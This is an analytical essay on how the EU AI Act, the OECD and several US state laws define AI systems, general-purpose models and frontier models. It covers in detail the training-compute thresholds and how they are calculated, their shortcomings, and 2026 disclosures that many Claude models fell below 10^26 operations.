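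In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and removed all techniques from the definition, bringing it close to the OECD's 2019 text. A draft opinion from Parliament's legal affairs committee had instead recommended limiting the definition mainly to machine learning. This would have been easier to apply but would have left out expert systems.

### What the final text gained and lost

Article 3(1) of the final AI Act largely follows the OECD's 2023 wording. An AI system must be machine-based and have objectives, whether explicit or implicit, and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs can be decisions, recommendations or predictions, as well as content such as text. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but does not have to.

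The EU's definition differs from the OECD's revised one in how it treats autonomy. Article 3(1) requires that a system be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase the OECD had just replaced because it could be misread. The EU also makes some independence from human control a condition of being an AI system, whereas the OECD only observes, in a separate sentence, that systems differ in autonomy.

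Because the EU dropped the list, its definition does not need an amendment for each new technique, and a developer cannot fall outside it just by using a method missing from an annex. The change also brought the EU's wording close to that used elsewhere, including in the Council of Europe's draft convention on AI of December 2023.

The definition based on inference lost the main advantage of a list of techniques, which is that developers can easily apply it, because they may not know whether their product "infers". Trincado Castán found no explanation of the word in the Council's documents. An international technical standard defines inference as reasoning from known premises to a conclusion, which, read generously, would include what a tax calculator does.

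Recital 12 says that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also says that the techniques that make inference possible "include" machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which were the first two groups in the deleted annex. Trincado Castán reads these as examples, because "include" leaves room for other techniques and a closed list would defeat the purpose of the new definition. That is the better reading, but anyone who wants to know what "infers" means still has to start with a list of techniques.

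### The 2025 guidelines

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. Four days later the European Commission approved draft guidance on it, and it formally adopted the text that July. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude four groups of systems:

- systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, "such as linear or logistic regression methods"
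- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or calculating an average from a survey
- classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, as in a traditional chess program
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's

Some of these exclusions make sense, since an AI law doesn't need to cover database queries. The guidelines also address part of Mitchell's complaint about weather forecasts by excluding physics-based simulations, even if machine learning speeds up some of the calculations. A forecasting model that learned from past weather data, with no physics, would presumably still count as an AI system.

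But three of the exclusions depend at least partly on technique. The Commission wanted a list of AI techniques in 2021, and legislators removed it. The Commission's guidelines now list methods that do not count as AI, and this list can also go out of date. If engineers found a dangerous use for classical heuristics, the guidelines would still describe such programs as outside the definition.

The guidelines are also inconsistent. They name "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that enable inference, but exclude a chess program that works by search. They treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

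One of the Commission's tests brings the AI effect into the law. Under the guidelines, one sign that a system does only basic data processing is that "it has been used in consolidated manner for many years". A method could therefore fall outside the law's scope merely by becoming familiar, although Schuett expected a legal definition to be immune to the AI effect. Long use by lenders does not reduce the harm a system can do to a loan applicant.

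*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, criticises another test in the Commission's guidelines, which excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. Taken literally, this would exclude an elaborate neural network that predicted no better than a simple average. A company could then escape the Act because its product worked badly, although the people it affects need protection from bad predictions. The Commission probably meant to exclude only trivial predictors, since all its examples are of that kind, but its wording is broader.

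The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively. In the guidelines, the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that an exhaustive list of systems is impossible. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* reports that the Commission intends to update them as new cases arise. They are easier to revise than the Act, but a court could disagree with the guidance a company has relied on.

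### Five systems under four wordings

The definitions are easiest to compare by applying them to particular systems. One example is a credit score of the form *score = a + b × income − c × debt*. In linear regression, a computer chooses the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the records of past loans, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The lender then uses the score to accept or refuse new applicants.

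The chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, rates the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote, and chooses the move with the best guaranteed outcome. The expert system recommends a diagnosis by combining rules supplied by doctors. The language model writes a chatbot's replies. The coding agent is a language model that can also plan a programming task, edit files and run the code.

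The table gives the most natural reading of each text. These are not court rulings.

| System | OECD, 2019 | Section 238(g), 2018 | EU draft, 2021 | Final EU text and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-regression credit score | Yes: it predicts repayment | Probably: it improves when given data | Yes: a statistical approach | Doubtful: it learns from data, but the guidelines treat linear regression as basic data processing |
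| Chess program using search | Yes: it decides on moves | Yes: it plans towards a goal | Yes: a search method | Probably not: the guidelines exclude this kind of program |
| Hand-written expert system | Yes: it makes recommendations | Probably: diagnosis requires human-like cognition | Yes: the annex names expert systems | Probably, if it reasons from the doctors' rules; no, if it only executes fixed instructions |
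| Language model in a chatbot | Probably: "content" is missing, but generating text is a form of prediction | Yes: a neural network that communicates | Yes: machine learning that generates content | Yes: the guidelines give language models as an example |
| Coding agent | Yes, though it sets some of its own intermediate goals | Yes: a software agent that plans and acts | Yes: machine learning | Yes: it infers, and works with some autonomy |

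All four wordings still count the newest systems, including chatbots and agents, as AI. This includes the two older definitions, which look dated because Congress and the OECD wrote them before ChatGPT existed. The doubts in the final column concern techniques that are decades old. The EU regulates general-purpose models separately, under another definition.

Credit scoring is the most important doubtful case, because the AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A lender that scores applicants with a neural network clearly has an AI system, but one that uses linear regression can cite the guidelines to argue that it doesn't, even though both methods may reject the same applicants. Critics of the 2021 list warned that developers would choose techniques to avoid the law, and the guidelines now create that incentive.

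The lender's argument may well fail. The guidelines mention linear regression in a passage about improving mathematical optimisation, which is different from deciding who gets a loan. Elsewhere they describe learning from examples with known outcomes as a standard form of machine learning, and the regression does this with past loans. A court that looked only at Article 3(1) could reasonably find that the score is AI.

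The word "infers" also makes it matter where a formula came from. If the lender's managers had chosen *a*, *b* and *c* themselves, from experience, the software would be applying rules that people alone had defined. Recital 12 would then exclude it, even if the formula contained the same numbers. Under the OECD's 2019 definition both versions would count, because both make predictions for an objective that people have set.

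The hand-written expert system is harder to classify, since people wrote all its rules too. The guidelines distinguish between carrying out fixed instructions and drawing new conclusions from encoded knowledge. A program that says "if the temperature is above 38 degrees, print 'fever'" only carries out an instruction. One that combines hundreds of rules to reach a diagnosis that no single rule contains draws a new conclusion. Many business programs fall between the two. The Act supports including some untrained systems, because Article 10 has a provision for high-risk AI systems developed without training a model.

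### What the 2026 amendment left alone

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, did not settle what "infers" means or write the Commission's exclusions into the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending text, which changes only one existing definition in Article 3, that of a "safety component", and adds two for small and medium-sized companies. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) is unchanged.

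The amendment still changed which systems some duties apply to. A product's AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component. Under the new text, a system used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A system excluded in this way is still an AI system under Article 3(1), but its maker may have fewer obligations.

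### When the source changes and the copies do not

An OECD revision does not change statutes that copied the earlier text. When the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" in 2023, the phrase stayed in section 9401(3), and only Congress can remove it. President Biden's executive order on AI adopted that section's definition on 30 October 2023, nine days before the OECD's revision. The responsible OECD committee had approved the new draft two weeks before the order.

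The order referred to the statute instead of reproducing its words, which can keep two texts consistent when one changes. But when one statute cites a numbered section of another, American courts generally read the citation as adopting the section's wording at the time the citing statute passed. So if Congress updated section 9401(3), some existing laws that cite it might keep the old meaning unless Congress said otherwise.

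Cross-references can also carry a definition into a law with a different purpose. Trincado Castán discusses an EU proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, which referred to the AI Act's definition. Sharing a definition would have prevented a product from counting as AI under one EU law but not the other. But if the definition had been too broad or too narrow, the mistake would have affected both laws.

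When the OECD revises its definition, a company could also argue that a law copied from the old version is narrower than people had assumed. If the OECD needed to add "content", the company might say, then the 2019 wording that Congress copied must not cover systems that generate text. The Seventh Circuit reasoned similarly when it took an amendment about text messages as evidence against reading another part of the robocall law broadly. The argument is weaker here because the OECD presented the addition of "content" as a clarification. Walker thinks section 9401(3) can cover generative AI, but he warns that people could misread it because it lacks the word "generate".

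He wants Congress to align the statute with the OECD definition. His proposed text adds generation, autonomy and adaptation, but it keeps the American sentence on perception and models and a reference to human-defined objectives, which may be "direct or indirect". It would therefore be another variant of the OECD definition. Colorado's AI law of May 2024 had already created one by adopting the revised OECD definition without its sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness.

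Even specialists have trouble keeping so many similar definitions apart. Custis lists Article 3(1) of the AI Act among the provisions that use the OECD's 2019 definition, but the article's wording on inference, content and implicit objectives matches the 2023 revision. A company that relied on that list would wrongly expect Article 3(1) to include the 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives".

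## General-purpose models, a category missing from the first draft of the EU AI Act

A language model easily met the definition of an AI system in the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021. But most of the draft's duties depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use intended by its provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The draft had no category for a model offered without a specific purpose.

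### Duties based on intended purpose

The Commission sorted uses of AI by risk. It proposed to ban a few, such as some forms of social scoring, and classed others as high-risk, including certain uses in education, law enforcement and migration. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, document their work and test for accuracy. Providers of chatbots would mainly have to tell people that they were dealing with a machine.

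These rules suit a program that marks exams, because its provider means it for education. A large language model can mark exams too, but it can also translate, summarise and write code, and its developer need not intend any of these uses. Suppose a small software company built an exam marker on top of such a model. As the provider of a high-risk system, the company would have to document the training data. Only the model's developer would know what that data was, but the developer would have no obligations under the high-risk rules.

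Governments noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT came out. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise text with a new Article 52a. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), the article explicitly excluded general-purpose systems from the law unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. Under the accompanying recital, such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

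Intended purpose was a poor test for these systems because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), they can be used in ways their developers never intended. France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. Its text of 13 May deleted Article 52a. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the text also brought into the Act's scope general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". Developers would now have some duties because of how others might use their systems.

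The Council of the European Union discussed the proposal on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. According to *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), by the law firm CMS, the Act at that stage still based its rules on a system's intended use, and the success of generative AI then called this approach into question. The Council's version had an article on general-purpose systems, but Parliament went further in 2023 and proposed duties for providers of foundation models as such. Late in the final negotiations, a Council note still listed the subject among three remaining topics.

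In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed separate rules for models, arguing that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (Ojanen, 2025, *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*). Industry associations made a similar objection. Negotiators still included a chapter on general-purpose AI models in the agreement they reached that December.

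Under this chapter, every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. It must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, though many open-source providers are exempt from these two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. In the exam example, the software company remains responsible for its exam-marking software, but the model's developer now has duties too.

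### When a model counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose AI model to be competent at a wide range of tasks and to display "significant generality", but doesn't specify how much generality is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give a simpler indication, under which a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

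The Commission based its figure of 10^23 FLOP on a recital that mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For a billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had suggested a lower figure during its consultation, but raised it after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were non-commercial research models, which did not represent the models the Act should cover.

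A model's abilities take precedence over the 10^23 FLOP threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### When a general-purpose model has systemic risk

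Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, the model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed this threshold. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the duty can arise before training begins.

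With its notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception. It could submit actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The company has to supply the evidence, and it must comply with the extra duties while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on its safety precautions, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

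The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must first conclude, based on criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model that a company never releases may come under these rules.

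If a company modifies another company's model, the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

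The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the one-third compute threshold. A modifier could make a model more dangerous with much less compute, for example by training it to answer requests it used to refuse. The broader test of significant change could still cover that modifier, but a company that checked only the compute threshold would think it had no duties.

### A moving standard and a fixed number

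The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve, and it compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. But the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations stays the same until the Commission or legislators change it.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was among the most advanced models of its time. It took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, so it would have met both the Act's capability standard and its compute threshold. A company that trained an equally capable model with the same compute in 2026 would still have to notify the Commission, although its model would be far behind the best. The company would have a good argument for an exception, but the Commission would have to assess such arguments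 one model at a time.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold can also miss models, as can the 10^26 threshold in American laws. If a developer matched the best models with less than 10^25 FLOP, its model would meet the definition in Article 3(64), and the extra duties would apply in principle. But a developer normally has to notify the Commission only when a model reaches the threshold, so the Commission might have to find this model itself.

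Article 51(3) provides a way to keep the number consistent with the standard. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. The Commission largely judges for itself when a change is necessary, which weakens the requirement.

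So far the Commission appears not to have used this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans for an update. France and Germany, which had opposed the rules for models two years earlier, wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

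An internal Commission note of February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the Commission's reliance on compute. In April, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). It was still 10^25 floating-point operations in October (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

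### How many models have crossed the line

When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, only four known models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had counted 24 by the end of 2024, about 30 by April 2025, and 33 from 12 developers by June 2025.

These counts rely heavily on estimates, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. It inferred the compute of some others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. It also listed 22 models that were probably below the compute threshold but might be above it.

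The number of models in the legal sense may be smaller, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks both probably build on an existing model.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the compute threshold up to 2028. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 6.3-fold from past data on training and 3.4-fold from another forecast. They gave the lower figure three times the weight. They also assumed that developers would use 40% of total compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

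Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. For each range of sizes, the simulation drew models at random until it had used up that range's compute, then counted the models above the line. The result depends heavily on how much of a year's training compute goes into the largest model, so they varied this share, mostly between 5% and 50%, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

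The table gives their forecasts for the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP, with Epoch AI's counts for comparison.

| End of year | Low (5th percentile) | Median | High (95th percentile) | Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18 | 23 | 27 | 24 |
| 2025 | 32 | 45 | 64 | 33 by June |
| 2026 | 51 | 77 | 119 | – |
| 2027 | 76 | 117 | 201 | – |
| 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 | – |

The close match for 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kumar and Manning used the actual size of that year's largest known model. The June 2025 count is a better test, and it had already passed the low forecast for the end of that year. At the same pace of nine models in about six months, the total would have reached roughly 42 by December, close to the median forecast. Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025, so the later forecasts remain untested. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would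 probably cross the threshold within months, which fits the median forecast of 32 more during 2026 but is also only a prediction.

The Act will not cover every model in these forecasts, since some Chinese developers, for example, may not offer theirs in Europe. But companies that modify models could add to the number covered. Kumar and Manning also used a database of notable models, which leaves out some lesser-known ones.

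A growing number of models means more work for the Commission, which gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days earlier, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the median forecast for the end of 2026 is right and most of those models are available in Europe, the unit will have about two models for each member of staff. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a separate projection, concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

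Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Their median forecast is that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a rule would suit Article 3(64), which also compares models with the most advanced ones. But a developer's duties could then depend on how much compute a competitor had used. Another problem, which Article 3(64) already has, is that if a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, a model at that level does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one.

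### Whether the late addition was a failure

The European Parliament's summary of the 2021 proposal described its definition of AI as "future-proof". The definition covered ChatGPT, but critics could fairly say that legislators had designed a law for products with known uses and then had to add rules for general-purpose models. In the subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared this to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

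Ojanen replies that the Act would have been badly outdated without rules for general-purpose models, and that these rules made it more durable even though they departed from technology neutrality. This is a persuasive argument for adding the missing category. But Ojanen judges durability largely by whether a law's scope can expand to include new technology. A threshold that covers a growing number of ordinary models also expands a law's scope, so over-inclusion could count as success by that measure.

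Another, simpler defence is that the legislative process worked as it should. The 2021 text was only a proposal, and legislators amended it before any of its duties applied, so no developer escaped a European duty that was already in force. France had proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the law six months before ChatGPT's release, so legislators did not act only because of ChatGPT.

Timing still helped a great deal. If the EU had adopted the Slovenian text quickly, the exemption would have been law when ChatGPT came out, and removing it would have required an amendment. Fixing the draft was also slow. The political agreement came two years and eight months after the proposal, the duties for models began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement started a year later.

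Criticism of the late patch applies better to the Act's training compute threshold than to the category of general-purpose models. Negotiators chose 10^25 floating-point operations when only a handful of models exceeded it, and the threshold was already due for review by the time the Commission could enforce the rules. But the negotiators foresaw that it would go out of date, and the Commission has had the power to change it since August 2024.

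## Frontier models defined by training compute in American law

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this. American laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time, use a threshold ten times higher and make it part of the definition. In California, New York and Illinois, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train. This definition still covers a model long after better ones have overtaken it, and it excludes any model trained with less compute, however capable.

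### How the number spread

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold for training compute. Companies that trained models above it had to tell the federal government about their training and safety tests. The threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. No model on the market had crossed it when the order was issued, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank.

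In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the executive order's compute threshold in a set of export rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, to identify what Kumar and Manning describe as "controlled models", which were subject to a number of requirements. President Trump revoked the executive order that month, and the department abandoned the export rules in May. The first model to cross the threshold was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February.

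In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. A second bill, SB 53, followed the group's advice and became law that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls the second bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it relies on transparency.

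SB 53 sets three conditions for a frontier model. It must be an AI model, which the law defines in nearly the same words as the OECD's revised definition of 2023. It must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its training must also have used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Thousands of models meet the first two conditions, so the definition is narrow almost entirely because of the compute threshold.

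The law defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a compute threshold similar to California's but worded it differently. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that wording with California's. Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's definition, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California's SB 53 inspired the other two.

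The shared threshold helps companies that operate in all three states, since they have to do the calculation only once. But if 10^26 is the wrong number, all three states have the same error in their laws, and Congress may copy it.

### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four more.

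Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is well above the European threshold, but Meta would have needed more than two and a half times as much computation to reach the American one. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token therefore counts as having 100 billion.

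The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training software rewards good attempts. SB 53 also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications.

Training after pretraining can determine whether a model is covered. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. In reinforcement learning, producing each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from 20 trillion tokens of its own attempts, this stage adds 8 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.2 × 10^25 operations. The total is then 1.04 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier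 model.

The count ignores the size of each operation, unlike the processing score in the chip export rules. SB 53 treats an eight-bit operation and a sixteen-bit one alike, although the eight-bit one is faster and cheaper. Its definition also does not mention the computation used when one model generates training data for another, which the recitals of the EU's AI Act do count.

### What legislators took out

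New York's original text also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens written by a frontier model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. That is about 1/56 of the 10^26 threshold, yet the small model may acquire much of the larger model's ability. The original Act considered such a model's origin as well as its compute, but the March 2026 amendments removed that clause, so the model is now covered only if its own training reaches 10^26 operations.

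The same amendments removed a condition that training had to cost at least $100 million in computing, which made the law broader and probably more durable. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. A fall of less than 30% in the price of computing would therefore have exempted such a model under the old condition. Export officials made a similar fix after Nvidia released the A800.

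An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer through regulations, without a new statute. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this power while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

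In place of the Attorney General's power, California Business and Professions Code section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to advise each year on whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer need changing, and in what way. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists a due date every year after that. The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to follow them.

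This loss may not be serious. The Attorney General might have been as slow to use the power as the European Commission has been to use its own, and elected legislators should arguably decide any change to who must comply with a law. Still, California's process can hardly be faster than the Commerce Department's year-long response to the A800, since it requires a report, then a bill, and then usually a wait until the following January for the new law to take effect.

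### Compute as a first filter

There is a reasonable case for using compute despite these problems. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. It correlates with what models can do, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can also partly check it, for example from records of how many chips a company used and for how long. A test of dangerous abilities lacks these practical advantages, because nobody can run it until the model exists and people agree on what to test.

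But they recommend compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger a notification and then closer study, such as evaluations of the model's abilities, and the results should determine the precautions. They also want regulators to update their thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

The American laws use a compute threshold as a filter but omit most of the steps that should follow it. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations can't get an exemption by showing that the model is harmless, and officials can't designate a dangerous model below the threshold. The second gap matters more, because the law gives nobody a reason to examine a dangerous model that the threshold misses, while the developer of a harmless model above it has to write some documents.

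The computer scientist Sara Hooker is more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the existing thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which much smaller models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B soon outperformed. Using the published token counts, 3.5 trillion for Falcon and about 15 trillion for Llama, the formula gives about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama, about a fifth of the 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon.

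The example is strong evidence against using compute to compare ability across years and developers. It is weaker evidence against using compute to compare one developer's models from the same year, since larger training runs generally do produce more capable models in that case. Hooker recommends thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk, so her position is fairly close in practice to that of Heim and Koessler.

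Epoch AI also regards training compute as a useful proxy, but lists distillation, synthetic data and reasoning models among the developments that weaken it. Distillation and synthetic data both transfer ability from one model to another, while the law counts mainly the compute that the second model's developer used for training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they can get better results from more computation after training, which a limit on training compute doesn't count.

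The Center for Data Innovation also cites pruning and quantization, two ways of making a finished model smaller. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little, and quantization stores the rest less precisely. These may be less of a loophole than they seem, because the computation used to train the original model is still part of the smaller model's training history, and a court could reasonably include it when a frontier developer shrinks its own model. That argument would be harder to make against a company that used only a frontier model's outputs.

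### Claude models below the line

Until December 2026, critics had to rely mostly on outside estimates and on models that were no longer the best. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

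The same day, his colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute and that some models had used far less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. He warned that a regulation based only on that number could miss capable models, and mentioned July's incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a case it had left out. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that publishing them had drawbacks but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

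McCandlish clarified in a post that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 counts later training too, so if Anthropic had given only pretraining figures, some of these models might still have exceeded the legal threshold.

This is strong evidence that the state laws' definition is under-inclusive. The laws are meant to cover models at the frontier, but some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 did not meet the definition. Grok 3 had passed the same training compute threshold almost two years earlier and is still legally a frontier model.

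"Most" does leave room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26. He thought some models in the cheaper Opus series had probably used less, though he was guessing at the figures for particular models.

The discussion also covered proposals for an international agreement to slow AI development, some of which rely on monitoring the large computing clusters that can train dangerous models. backslashN worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. For example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. Such a model would stay near the American legal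 threshold for now, but another threefold improvement would cut the compute needed to about 3 × 10^25.

### Duties that depend on the model

SB 53 covers Anthropic even though most of its recent models are below the compute threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single frontier model, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. But most of the law's requirements apply only to a developer's frontier models. The table lists the main requirements, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes them.

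| Duty | Which companies | Which models |
|---|---|---|
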